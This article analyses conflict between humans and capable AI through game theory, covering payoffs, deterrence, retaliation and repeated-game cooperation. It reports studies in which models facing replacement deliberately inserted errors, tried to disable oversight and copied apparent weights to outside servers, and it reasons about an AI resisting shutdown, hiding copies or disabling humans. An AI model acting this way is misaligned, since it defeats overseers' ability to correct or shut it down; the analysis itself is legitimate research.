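# Mutual destruction or compromise: the game theory of repeated conflict between humans and AI

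## The question and the game theory it needs

The game theory of conflict between humans and artificial intelligence (AI) studies how two sides with different goals would act if each could disable the other. The usual starting point is a disagreement over shutdown. A company owns an AI system that can plan and act over long periods, and finds that the system's goals only partly match its own. The company may switch the system off or retrain it to change its goals. Either step would stop the system from achieving its current goals, so a system with almost any goals has a reason to resist. Each side must then decide whether to attack the other or coexist with it.

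The law-review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) traces how such a disagreement could grow. Under present law an AI is property, and its owner may copy, modify or delete it at will. The owner also has a commercial motive to replace it, because a system whose goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent is worth much less than one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. If the system resists by copying itself to outside servers or harming someone at the company, police, courts and probably governments will take the owner's side. A system that foresaw this would count all of them as opponents from the start, and might do best to disable human institutions in general.

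There is some evidence for the resistance, though not for the escalation. Salib and Goldstein cite two studies in which researchers told versions of the language models Claude and GPT-4 that systems with other goals would replace them. The models deliberately put errors in their answers, tried to disable oversight, and copied what appeared to be their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server.

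### Moves and payoffs

The models reduce this situation to a choice between attacking, which means trying to disable the other side for good, and holding off, which means leaving it able to act. Salib and Goldstein call the peaceful move "ignore" and define attack broadly. It covers shutdown, retraining and total control by humans, and any strategy by the AI that might stop humans from pursuing their goals. Retiring an old model, which a software company would regard as routine maintenance, therefore counts as an attack if the model has goals that retirement would defeat.

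They also treat every attack as all-out, since each side has reason to leave the other unable to retaliate. An AI that killed only the executive who ordered its shutdown would face reprisals from a much larger group of people, and humans who disabled an AI only for a while could expect it to hit back.

Confrontation here means a course of play in which at least one side attacks. Compromise means one in which neither side attacks and each accepts less than it would have if the other were gone. It requires neither a treaty nor goodwill. The AI leaves humans with resources it could use, and humans let the AI keep running even though it uses computing power for goals they do not share.

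Each side has two moves, so there are four outcomes. Game theorists give each side a payoff for each outcome, a number that measures how good the outcome is by that side's own goals. They conventionally label the four payoffs with letters.

| Payoffs (humans first, AI second) | AI attacks | AI holds off |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | P, P | T, S |
| **Humans hold off** | S, T | R, R |

T, for "temptation", is a side's payoff from attacking a peaceful opponent. R, for "reward", is its payoff from mutual peace, and P, for "punishment", is its payoff from mutual attack. S, for "sucker's payoff", is its payoff from staying peaceful while the other side attacks. Both sides' payoffs use the same letters, but the values may differ, since an AI that controls few resources may have less to lose in a fight than humans.

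All four payoffs are net values. T is the value of having the world to oneself minus the cost of the weapons, the damage done in the fighting and the risk of losing. R can therefore be greater than T even for a side that gives up a lot by compromising.

Each side's best move depends on two comparisons. If it expects the other to hold off, it compares T with R; if it expects an attack, it compares P with S. When T is greater than R and P is greater than S, attacking is the better move whatever the other side does, which makes it a dominant strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of moves from which neither side can gain by changing its own move alone. If attacking is dominant for both sides, mutual attack is the only Nash equilibrium, even when both would be better off at peace.

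That case, with T > R > P > S, is the prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, or assurance game, R > T and P > S, so each side does best to match what it expects the other to do, and both peace and mutual attack are equilibria. In chicken, T > R > S > P, so mutual attack is the worst outcome for both sides and each wants the other to give way. Chicken has two equilibria in which neither side randomises, and in each of them one side attacks while the other stays peaceful.

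### One encounter and many

In a repeated game, the two sides face the same choice round after round, rather than only once as in a one-shot game. Each side can base its next move on what the other has done so far, so promises and threats about future conduct can affect what is rational now.

To compare a gain today with gains in later rounds, a player needs a weight for the future. The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of the next round relative to this one. A unit of payoff one round away counts as δ, and a unit two rounds away as δ². Suppose a player receives one unit now and one in every later round for ever, and call the value of the whole stream V. After the first unit, what remains is the same stream one round late, so V = 1 + δV, which gives

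V = 1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + … = 1/(1 − δ).

The endless stream is worth 100 when δ = 0.99, 10 when δ = 0.9, and 2 when δ = 0.5. Its value is very sensitive to δ when δ is close to 1, so a fall from 0.99 to 0.98 halves it.

δ can stand for patience, or it can stand for the chance that there is a next round at all. If a game has a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each round, it will last 100 rounds on average. Where impatience and the risk of an ending are both present, the two factors multiply. The length of a round matters as well. A factor of 0.99 per day shrinks to about 0.03 over a year, so the same number describes a patient player if rounds last a year and a very impatient one if they last a day.

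In an ordinary repeated game, a trader who has been cheated can refuse to deal with the cheat in the next round. In the kind of conflict that Salib and Goldstein describe, the victim of a successful all-out attack has no next round, and the attacker may keep the gains for as long as compromise would have lasted. Whether compromise is worth more than confrontation then depends on how receiving R in every round forever compares with the whole future that would follow an attack, including the chance that the attack fails.

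### Two meanings of mutual destruction

Writers on conflict use "mutual destruction" for two things. It can mean the outcome of rational play, in which both sides attack because neither can do better given what the other is doing. It can also mean an outcome so bad that fear of it keeps both sides from attacking, as in the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy, so the destruction never happens unless deterrence fails.

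The payoffs behind these meanings also differ. Mutual attack is an equilibrium only if P is at least as great as S, so that a side under attack does no worse by fighting than by holding off. Even if P is terrible, a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking when S is slightly worse.

Deterrence can work in two ways. First, each side may be able to retaliate even after a surprise attack, so an attacker who hoped for T gets something close to P, which is worse than peace. Second, P may be lower than S, as in chicken, so a side that expects an attack would rather give way than fight, which is the logic of brinkmanship. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for language models, also pairs chicken with brinkmanship, the prisoner's dilemma with capability races, and the stag hunt with the adoption of safe practices. The second kind of deterrence is precarious,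 because a side that can convince its opponent that it will attack regardless gets T.

Salib and Goldstein conflate the two meanings at one point. They describe mutual conflict as the worst result for everyone, yet in their table a side gets 1,000 from mutual attack and 0 from not attacking when the other side does. Mutual attack is worst only when the two sides' payoffs are added together. If it were the worst outcome for each side separately, with the rest of the ordering unchanged, the game would be chicken, and mutual attack would no longer be an equilibrium.

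In their account of all-out attack, a side strikes to disable its opponent permanently because a surviving opponent could strike back. They concede in a footnote that one could question this if neither humans nor AI could credibly threaten a devastating second strike. An awkward consequence of the reasoning is that fear of retaliation does less to deter an attack the more reliably that attack would disable its victim.

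### What the models assume

Three works supply the main models of human–AI conflict. Salib and Goldstein argue that present law probably puts humans and AI in a prisoner's dilemma, and look for legal rights for AI that would change the payoffs. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, borrows a model from international relations in which two parties can either divide a pot of resources or fight over it at a cost, and asks why AI and humans might fail to agree on a division. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an AI that faces some chance of shutdown in every period, and calculates when seizing control would be worth more to it than continuing to cooperate.

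All three treat "humans" and "AI" as single players. Salib and Goldstein borrow this practice from classic work on war, which gives a whole state one set of moves and payoffs. They think it may hardly be a simplification for the AI, because millions of copies of one system, with identical goals and the ability to coordinate, would act as one decision-maker. Goldstein also means his analysis to cover looser groups, such as a union or corporation of different AI systems, as long as they can gather enough power to fight.

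Treating the human side as a single player is harder to defend. Salib and Goldstein observe that a company which shuts down a misaligned AI keeps the benefit, while the risk of retaliation falls mostly on other people. A company might therefore attack where humanity as a whole would hold off if it could choose, and a model with a single human payoff can't represent this difference. Saklakov leaves rival AIs and rival human factions to future work, but conjectures that a single AI that would gain from seizing power could upset the peace among all the others.

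The models also concern AI of what Salib and Goldstein call moderate power, meaning AI of very roughly human ability that is too strong for humans to control at will and too weak to be certain of winning. This is a wide range between two extremes. Humans can reliably control a low-power system however much its goals differ from theirs, as with GPT-4, which its owner could turn off at once. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity if it chose to. Neither extreme involves much of a game, because one side can simply get its way. Goldstein draws the same limits under the name "human-level power", and notes that strategic models of conflict don't apply to people who step on anthills. Saklakov departs from this assumption by having any attempt the AI makes to take control succeed, though the AI may be shut down while it waits. This makes attack look better than it would for an AI that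 might lose.

The goals of the two sides must conflict, but not completely. They can conflict even if the AI is neither conscious nor malicious, simply because both sides need resources and humans would prefer to run a different system. If the conflict were total, every gain for one side would be an equal loss for the other, so no outcome could be better than another for both, and neither side would have a reason to compromise. But fighting uses up and destroys things that both sides could have used, so they share an interest in limiting it.

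Finally, each side plays rationally, meaning that it picks the move with the highest expected payoff and expects its opponent to do the same. Saklakov adds that each knows the other's incentives. Goldstein describes rational play as a worst-case assumption because war may come even when both sides follow their best strategies. The label is slightly odd, since blunders can start wars that rational players would have avoided, but the assumption separates dangers caused by the payoffs from those caused by mistakes.

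Some critics think that games like these are too simple. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) discusses a 2025 model by the philosopher Totschnig, who uses an assurance game to represent a period in which humans and AI could each eliminate the other. He concludes that surrendering first is humanity's best option if the probability that the AI is cooperative exceeds a fairly moderate threshold. Mossakowski and Grass object that humans have options besides attack and surrender, such as showing that they are willing to cooperate. They also object that one turn for each player is too few.

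A repeated game answers the complaint about turns but only partly answers the complaint about options. A side that holds off keeps its power to act, so holding off is not surrender. But a choice between two moves still leaves out partial measures, such as restricting a system's internet access or bargaining over its share of computing power. Goldstein's model accommodates these better because the parties can settle on any of a range of divisions.

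## When payoffs make mutual destruction the outcome

Suppose humans and a capable AI face each other once, choose at the same moment and cannot take their choices back. Salib and Goldstein give this encounter the payoffs below, in arbitrary units.

| Payoffs (humans first, AI second) | AI attacks | AI holds off |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans hold off** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

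For each side, T = 5,000, R = 3,000, P = 1,000 and S = 0. If humans expect the AI to attack, they get 1,000 by attacking and 0 by holding off. If they expect it to hold off, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding off. Attacking is better in both cases. The AI faces the same payoffs, so mutual attack is the only Nash equilibrium, and each side gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would have gotten if both had held off.

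Attacking is the better choice no matter how likely the opponent is to attack. If the opponent attacks with probability q, attacking yields 1,000q + 2,000(1 − q) more than holding off, which is always at least 1,000. Reassurance fails in this game because the gain from attacking grows as q falls. If an AI convinced humans that it was peaceful, they would no longer need to attack in self-defense, but they would have a stronger incentive to attack to take advantage of its restraint.

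If both sides attack, they get a combined 2,000, compared with 5,000 if only one attacks and 6,000 if neither does. Neither side gains by stopping alone, because it would get 0 instead of 1,000.

Salib and Goldstein remark that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers. That is true of the prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt or in chicken, the size of the gaps between the payoffs determines how much the two sides can suspect each other before peace fails and how often fighting breaks out.

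### Four assumptions behind the numbers

Salib and Goldstein derive the order of the payoffs from four assumptions. The first is that a successful attacker gains the use of everything the victim would have consumed, which raises T relative to R. The second is that attacking uses up weapons, causes damage and risks a counterattack. These losses keep P below R, but they also lower T, so the first two assumptions don't determine whether T is greater than R.

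In the table, a one-sided attack reduces the total value from 6,000 at peace to 5,000, destroying a sixth of it, and the attacker keeps the rest. If the two sides would share equally at peace and the victim ends with nothing, a side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent as long as the attack destroys less than half the total. An attack that destroyed 3,500 would leave the winner with 2,500, less than the 3,000 it would have had at peace. How much a war between humans and AI would destroy is an empirical question, and much depends on whether the AI needs power stations, chip factories and skilled workers that the fighting would put at risk.

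The next assumption is that offence has the advantage over defence, so it is better to attack than to be attacked and have to defend. Read literally, this compares the attacker's payoff (T) with the victim's (S). The prisoner's dilemma instead requires P > S, meaning that a side facing an attack does better by attacking too. This usually follows when offence is strong, because a strike can weaken the other side's attack. It could fail for an AI with hidden copies of itself. If humans were shutting down only the copies they knew about, the AI might do better to stay quiet than to start a war that led them to search for the rest.

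To support this assumption, Salib and Goldstein cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that rational actors prefer to act offensively when conditions seem to favour offence and nobody can tell an offensive position from a defensive one. It seems likely that the two will be hard to tell apart with AI. A system that copies itself to outside servers may only want to survive a shutdown, but the copies would be just as useful in an attack. Engineers may build a faster way to cut power to every data centre as an emergency brake, but the AI could not know that they would use it only in emergencies.

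Finally, Salib and Goldstein assume that mutual attack destroys more resources than a one-sided attack, because collateral damage and the risk of destruction are higher when a party has invested in offensive force. In their table, mutual attack destroys 4,000 of the original 6,000, while a one-sided attack destroys 1,000. This larger loss makes the equilibrium wasteful, but it isn't the reason both sides attack.

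They note in a footnote that humans start with more resources, which may lower the AI's payoff from holding off while humans attack (S). A lower S widens the gap between P and S and strengthens the AI's reason to attack whenever it suspects that humans will.

### When peace is also an equilibrium

The prisoner's dilemma disappears if the fruits of peace are large enough to make R greater than T for both sides. Trade and shared infrastructure could do this, because an attacker would then lose a partner as well as a rival. One extension of the game lets the two economies depend on each other before the encounter begins, with these payoffs:

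| Payoffs (humans first, AI second) | Both attack | Only humans attack | Only AI attacks | Both hold off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Moderate integration** | 500, 500 | 3,000, 0 | 0, 4,000 | 3,500, 3,500 |
| **Deep integration** | 500, 500 | 2,000, 0 | 0, 3,000 | 4,000, 4,000 |

Under moderate integration, the AI manages supply chains and helps to run the electricity grid, while humans still operate the power plants and data centres. If the AI is peaceful, humans now do better by keeping the peace, which gets them 3,500, than by attacking, which gets them 3,000. The AI, however, does better by attacking whatever humans do, and gets 4,000 if they are peaceful. Humans expect this attack, so they attack too and get 500 instead of 0. Mutual attack is therefore still the only equilibrium, even though only the AI has a dominant reason to attack.

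Under deep integration, the AI depends on people to maintain and expand its data centres and to extract raw materials, and people depend on the AI too. Each side now gets more from peace than from attacking a peaceful opponent, so the game becomes a stag hunt, in which peace and mutual attack are both equilibria.

Which of them results depends on what each side believes about the other. If a side thinks that its opponent will attack with probability q, it expects qP + (1 − q)T from attacking and qS + (1 − q)R from holding off. Holding off is better when

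q < (R − T) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

The right-hand side is the critical belief, the chance of being attacked above which a side prefers to attack. For the AI under deep integration, R − T is 1,000 and P − S is 500, so its critical belief is 1,000/1,500, or about 0.67. Humans lose 2,000 by attacking a peaceful AI, and their critical belief is 2,000/2,500, or 0.8.

The same numbers determine which equilibrium is risk-dominant, meaning safer to play when neither side knows what the other will do. Peace is risk-dominant when the two sides' critical beliefs add up to more than 1, which means each must exceed one half if both sides have the same payoffs. Here they add up to 1.47, so peace is the safer choice as well as the better one.

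In a stag hunt, peace can break down at a much lower perceived risk of attack. Suppose P and S keep Salib and Goldstein's values, but T is 3,000 and R is 3,200. Peace is still worth more than three times as much as mutual attack, but the critical belief is 200/1,200, or 0.17, so a side that sees a one-in-five chance of attack will attack first. Peace is robust only if R is well above T.

Deep integration has a third equilibrium, in which humans attack with probability 0.67 and the AI with probability 0.8. At these probabilities, each side is indifferent between attacking and holding off. If either side becomes slightly more suspicious, both do best to attack, and if either becomes slightly less suspicious, both do best to hold off. A higher probability therefore means that peace can withstand more suspicion, and does not predict frequent war.

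Integration may not last. If robots took over the maintenance of data centres, the AI would have less to lose by attacking, and its T could rise from 3,000 to above 4,000. Attacking would then be its dominant move, as it is under moderate integration, even if humans depended on the AI as much as before.

Mossakowski and Grass report that Totschnig thinks war could break out even between two well-disposed sides. *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, a conference abstract by Totschnig (2023), suggests that the search for ways to control an AI might bring about the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. Control measures could have this effect if they raised the AI's estimate of the probability of a human attack above its critical belief. But a measure that made an AI attack less likely to succeed would also lower the AI's T and so raise its critical belief. Whether a given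 control measure makes war more likely depends on which increases more, the AI's estimate or its critical belief.

### Whether fear feeds on itself

Suspicion would be more dangerous if each side's fear increased the other's. The AI might fear an attack, humans might fear that this fear would lead it to strike, and the AI might fear their fear in turn, until a small initial doubt became a reason for war. Schelling (1980), in *Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a chapter first written in 1958, asked whether rational players could reason their way into war like this. His example was an armed householder who meets an armed burglar.

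He used a stag hunt in which R is 1, T is 0.5, P is 0 and S is −0.5. He then gave each side some probability of attacking when it shouldn't, whether because it was irrational, its true payoffs differed from those in the table, or someone launched the weapons by mistake. Both sides knew both probabilities.

When each side has a 0.2 probability of launching an unwanted attack, their fears don't compound and both still choose to hold off, although the risk lowers the value of peace from 1 to 0.64. The critical belief in this game is 0.5, meaning that a side attacks if it thinks the other is more likely than not to attack. If one side's probability of an unwanted attack is 0.8, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first side, foreseeing this, attacks as well. Both sides can still choose peace when their basic risks are just under one half, but war is certain once either side's risk goes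 above that, however reliable the other is.

Avoiding a spiral depends on both sides knowing the basic risks and acting on calculation rather than fear. At present, nobody can reliably estimate the chance that an AI would attack when it has no reason to. Schelling contrasts his rational players with people who shoot from nervousness and become more likely to shoot as they become more frightened. Each person's fear then increases the other's, and the spiral occurs. A government facing public panic about AI might behave more like these frightened people than like the rational players in his model.

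A longer encounter can also be more dangerous. In Schelling's version where the two sides take turns, each side has to consider the chance of an unwanted attack on any of its opponent's remaining moves. If that chance is 2 per cent on each move, the chance of at least one attack passes one half after 35 moves, and the side that moves first does best to attack at once.

### When mutual attack is the worst outcome for each side

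In chicken, a side under attack would rather give way than fight. We can turn Salib and Goldstein's game into chicken by swapping their two lowest payoffs, so that a side that gives way to an attack gets 1,000 (S) and mutual attack leaves each side with 0 (P). The game then has two equilibria in which neither side randomises. In each, one side attacks and gets 5,000, while the other gives way and gets 1,000.

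Each side would like to be the attacker, and if nothing settles which of them it will be, both may randomise. Suppose that each attacks with probability x. For a side to be willing to randomise, its two moves must be worth the same to it:

xP + (1 − x)T = xS + (1 − x)R.

Rearranging gives

x = (T − R) / [(T − R) + (S − P)].

With these payoffs, x is 2,000/3,000, or 0.67. Both sides attack in 44 per cent of encounters, only one attacks in another 44 per cent, and neither attacks in just 11 per cent. Each side gets 1,667 on average, a little over half of what it would get from peace.

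If mutual attack is catastrophic, with P at −100,000, the probability that a given side attacks falls to 2,000/103,000, or about 0.02, and both attack in roughly one encounter in 2,650. Each side's average payoff rises to about 2,960, almost the value of peace. Both sides are better off on average when mutual attack is more destructive, which is the case for deterrence by mutual assured destruction. The probability of attack never falls to zero, however, because a side certain of facing a peaceful opponent would attack.

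Biologists know chicken as the hawk–dove game, in which some animals fight over food or territory and others retreat. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*, apply it to humans and AI and expect a "dynamic balance" between competition and cooperation. That reading is natural for a large population of animals, where a probability of 0.67 can mean that two-thirds of them fight and the species survives many fights. But one humanity and one AI may play only once, and with P at 0 there is a four-in-nine chance that both attack.

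Randomised equilibria also give odd results when one side has much more to lose. Each side's probability of attack must leave its opponent indifferent, so it depends on the opponent's payoffs. If mutual attack is worth −100,000 to humans but 0 to the AI, humans attack with probability 0.67 and the AI with probability 0.02. The side with far more to lose attacks far more often, which is an implausible prediction. It seems more likely that the AI would find a way to commit itself to attacking and that humans would give way. That outcome is one of the equilibria in which neither side randomises.

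Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that others could model the conflict as an assurance game or as chicken, and that some of the paper's later conclusions depend on the payoffs. They choose the prisoner's dilemma for two reasons. It is a widely applicable model of life without law, including among humans, and it is the hardest of these games to resolve because attacking is the dominant strategy for both sides. If humans and AI may soon be caught in it, they argue, resolving it will require unusually strong solutions.

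The comparison with chicken supports their claim about difficulty. If a reform raises R above T in chicken, holding off becomes the better move whatever the opponent does, and peace is the only equilibrium. The same reform turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where suspicion can still lead to war. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore a sensible test for a proposed remedy, but its difficulty is not evidence that humans and AI are in one. Salib and Goldstein's conclusion that conflict is the default depends on T being greater than R.

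### What retaliation changes

In Salib and Goldstein's table, the victim of a one-sided attack is helpless. Suppose instead that it manages to retaliate with probability ρ (the Greek letter rho), and that retaliation leaves the attacker with 0. An attack on a peaceful opponent is then worth (1 − ρ)T on average. It stops paying once this is less than R, which happens when

ρ > (T − R) / T.

With T at 5,000 and R at 3,000, the threshold is 0.4. Retaliation can deter even if it is more likely to fail than to succeed, because the attacker risks the 3,000 it already has to gain another 2,000. Schelling reached a condition of the same form in a footnote. If victory is worth more than peace but surprise is uncertain, attacking is no longer worthwhile when the chance of surprise multiplied by the value of victory is less than the value of peace.

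Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee peace, because retaliation lowers T but leaves P and S unchanged. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 (P) by attacking and 0 (S) by holding off, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium alongside peace. Retaliation thus turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where peace again depends on what each side expects the other to do.

How likely an attack must seem before this peace breaks down depends partly on who can strike first. In the games so far, a side that attacks an attacker gets P, as if both attacks happened at once. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, considered a nuclear power that could strike before its opponent and get T even if the opponent had been about to attack. It prefers to strike when the chance of being attacked exceeds what he called the critical risk, (R − T)/(R − S). The table below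 applies both formulas to Salib and Goldstein's payoffs, with (1 − ρ)T in place of T.

| Chance of retaliation (ρ) | Average payoff from attacking a peaceful opponent | Critical belief if blows land together | Critical risk if the attacker strikes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2,500 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

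Just above the threshold, peace is very fragile. With even odds of retaliation, a side that sees a one-in-three chance of being attacked has enough reason to start a war if both sides would strike at the same time. If it has time to strike first, a one-in-six chance is enough. Under deep integration, the option of striking first lowers the chance of attack that the AI will tolerate before attacking from 0.67 to 0.25, and the chance that humans will tolerate from 0.8 to 0.5. Simultaneous games can therefore make peace look safer than it would be in a crisis where one side thought it had a few hours' warning.

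When retaliation is certain, Ellsberg's critical risk reaches 1, so a side would rather wait even if it knew an attack was coming. The critical belief in the simultaneous game reaches only 0.75 because the calculation keeps P, the payoff from mutual attack, at 1,000. This makes attacking look better than it would if each side could ruin the other in any circumstances. Mutual attack would then leave both with about 0, and a side under attack would gain nothing by attacking too.

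The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which is about rival states and laboratories, includes a model of nuclear conflict in which each country can retaliate after a first strike, but striking first weakens the other's ability to do so. The payoffs are 0 for peace, −2 for striking a peaceful opponent, −4 for mutual attack and −5 for holding off under attack. This is a stag hunt with a critical belief of two-thirds, meaning that a country does better by striking only if it thinks the chance of the other striking is above two-thirds. If retaliatory forces were perfectly secure, each country would prefer to hold off whatever the other did, but according to the essay, real forces never are.

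Deterrence, then, depends on whether a side's weapons would survive an attack, as well as how much damage they could do. Ellsberg illustrated this with a proposal to station fixed, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. Soviet forces could destroy most of them in a surprise attack, so they would do little to deter one. But they would be useful if the United States struck first, so both countries would have more reason to strike before the other did. Missiles in submarines or hardened silos had the opposite effect. A human ability to shut down AI systems resembles the exposed missiles if it depends on equipment that the AI could disable at the start of a war.

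Deterrence also has to work in both directions. Suppose humans could retaliate against an AI attack with probability 0.8, but an AI could do nothing once humans had shut it down. The AI would get 1,000 on average by attacking peaceful humans and 3,000 from peace, so it would prefer peace. Humans would still get 5,000 by attacking a peaceful AI, and attacking would be their dominant move. The AI would expect this and attack too, because it would get 1,000 from mutual attack and 0 from staying peaceful, so the outcome would again be mutual attack.

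In such a case humans could gain by making their own attack less likely to succeed, if the AI could see that they had done so. Schelling argued the same for nuclear powers, saying that a country may benefit from reducing its own capacity for surprise attack, or even from paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one of them can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business.

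## What standard theory says about cooperation in repeated games

In a repeated game, the prospect of retaliation in later rounds can deter an attack even if attacking is the dominant move in each round taken alone.

The theory applies to Salib and Goldstein's numbers only if they are read as payoffs per round. Peace then gives each side 3,000 in every round, and a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 in that round only. The victim loses one round's payoff and can hit back in the next, rather than being disabled for good. A cyberattack from which humans recover, or a suspension that leaves an AI intact, would fit the standard theory better.

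### How the threat of retaliation sustains peace

The simplest strategy of this kind is grim trigger. A side that plays it holds off until either side attacks, and then attacks in every later round.

Suppose humans play grim trigger. An AI that holds off receives R in every round, a stream worth R/(1 − δ). If it attacks now, it gets T in this round. Humans then attack from the next round on, and the AI's best reply is to attack too, so it gets P in every later round. That stream starts one round late and is worth δP/(1 − δ). The AI does at least as well by holding off if

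R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T at 5,000, R at 3,000 and P at 1,000, the threshold is 2,000/4,000, or 0.5. An AI that attacks gains 2,000 once but loses 2,000 in every later round, because war replaces peace. At δ = 0.5, the later losses have a total present value of 2,000, equal to the gain.

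The same calculation applies to humans, so peace is an equilibrium if both sides' discount factors are at least 0.5. The threat that sustains peace is credible because mutual attack is an equilibrium of the single-round game.

A round here is the time a victim needs to notice an attack and respond. If the AI's discount factor is 0.8 per year, its weight on the future takes a little over three years to fall to 0.5, so humans could take three years to retaliate and still deter it. If the factor is 0.8 per month, they have three months to retaliate.

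In a prisoner's dilemma, T is greater than R, so grim trigger fails to sustain peace if the chance of another round is below a positive minimum, (T − R)/(T − P). With a one-in-ten chance of another round, for example, Salib and Goldstein's payoffs make peace worth 3,333 and an attack worth 5,111. In the stag hunt that results from deep economic integration, R is greater than T, so the minimum is negative and peace is an equilibrium even if there is no second round.

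The minimum discount factor needed for cooperation can be low if peace is almost as good as a successful attack. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) studied prisoner's dilemmas with T at 50, P at 25 and S at 12. The minimum is 0.72 when R, the payoff from mutual cooperation, is 32. It falls to 0.40 when R is 40 and to 0.08 when R is 48. Under moderate integration, where the AI gets 4,000 by attacking and 3,500 from peace, the AI's minimum is 0.14.

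### Whether peace is safe to try

Permanent war is an equilibrium no matter how patient the two sides are, because the best reply to an opponent that always attacks is to always attack. A side willing to keep the peace must therefore consider how likely its opponent is to keep it too.

Dal Bó and Fréchette simplify the problem by letting each player choose between just two strategies, grim trigger and permanent attack. Peace is risk-dominant if grim trigger is the better choice against an opponent who is equally likely to play either. Against a grim-trigger opponent, peace gains R/(1 − δ) minus the value of attacking, T + δP/(1 − δ). Against a permanent attacker, it loses P − S in the first round, after which both strategies lead to war. The gain is at least as large as the loss when

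δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

With Salib and Goldstein's payoffs, this threshold is 3,000/5,000, or 0.6. For discount factors between 0.5 and 0.6, peace is an equilibrium but war is the safer choice. The table shows how suspicious the players can be at different discount factors before peace breaks down.

| Discount factor (δ) | Value of permanent peace | Value of attacking a grim-trigger opponent | Chance of facing a permanent attacker above which attacking is better |
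|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5,000 | 5,667 | Attacking is always better |
| 0.5 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 7,500 | 6,500 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 15,000 | 9,000 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 30,000 | 14,000 | 0.94 |

Peace quickly becomes robust because a peaceful side that meets a permanent attacker loses only 1,000 in the first round and then fights back. Repetition also strengthens peace in the fragile stag hunt, where T is 3,000 and R is 3,200. In a single encounter, a side attacks if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 17 per cent. In a repeated game with a discount factor of 0.5, it can stay peaceful even with a 71 per cent chance that its opponent is a permanent attacker.

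The grim-trigger threshold doesn't include S, since neither side ever gets S if both play grim trigger. *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (Breitmoser, 2013) explains that S still matters because the lower it is, the more a side risks by cooperating alone. Suppose each attack did as much harm to a peaceful victim as 15 rounds of peace do good, so that S was −45,000. Peace would still be an equilibrium at a discount factor of 0.5, but it would be risk-dominant only above 0.96. A side that would survive an attack badly damaged therefore needs far more confidence in its opponent, or far more patience, to cooperate than the grim-trigger threshold suggests.

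*Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011) also derives the stricter threshold, but from axioms about when players should cooperate. One axiom is that cooperation should disappear as S falls without limit. Another is that the temptation to attack (T − R) and the loss from being attacked (P − S) should count equally. The threshold has predicted behaviour in laboratory games well.

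### The folk theorems

Grim trigger is one of many strategies that can sustain peace, and such strategies can also sustain many other outcomes. The general results are called folk theorems because game theorists knew the basic idea before anyone published a proof.

In 1971 James Friedman proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than some equilibrium of the single-round game. They do this by threatening to play that equilibrium forever if anyone deviates. In Salib and Goldstein's game, the only single-round equilibrium is mutual attack, which gives each side 1,000, so Friedman's result covers every arrangement in which both sides average more than 1,000 per round.

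Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, allowed harsher punishments. Their result depends on each player's minimax payoff, the lowest payoff an opponent can force on a player who responds as well as possible. With two players, any feasible pair of average payoffs above these minimums can be sustained in equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1. In a prisoner's dilemma, a side's minimax payoff is P, because it can always attack an attacker. The range of equilibrium payoffs is therefore the same as Friedman's, but in other games it can be much wider.

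Punishment can be temporary. In Fudenberg and Maskin's two-player proof, the players punish each other for a fixed number of rounds after a deviation, then return to the original arrangement. If either player departs from the punishment, it restarts. With the payoffs above, one round of war doesn't deter an attack, because gaining 2,000 now outweighs losing 2,000 in the next round. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least 0.62, and three if δ is at least 0.55.

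In chicken, permanent mutual attack is not a credible threat, since a side under attack would rather give way. But the victim of an attack can credibly threaten to attack in every later round while the offender gives way, because one side attacking and the other giving way is an equilibrium of chicken. If S is 1,000, P is 0 and the other payoffs are unchanged, an offender gains 2,000 once and then gets 1,000 per round instead of 3,000. The threshold is again 0.5.

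For three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin add a condition, roughly that the game allows each player to be rewarded or punished separately. In their example of a game without this property, three players always receive identical payoffs, so nobody can punish one player without hurting all three equally, and some low payoffs cannot be sustained. The two-player result therefore doesn't automatically apply to a world of several companies, governments and AI systems.

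These results show that peace is possible, but not that the two sides will reach it. Suppose humans attack every other round and the AI never resists. Humans then average 4,000 per round and the AI averages 1,500. The AI still does better than the 1,000 it would get from permanent war, so this arrangement, like peace, is an equilibrium if both sides are patient enough. The same is true if the roles are reversed.

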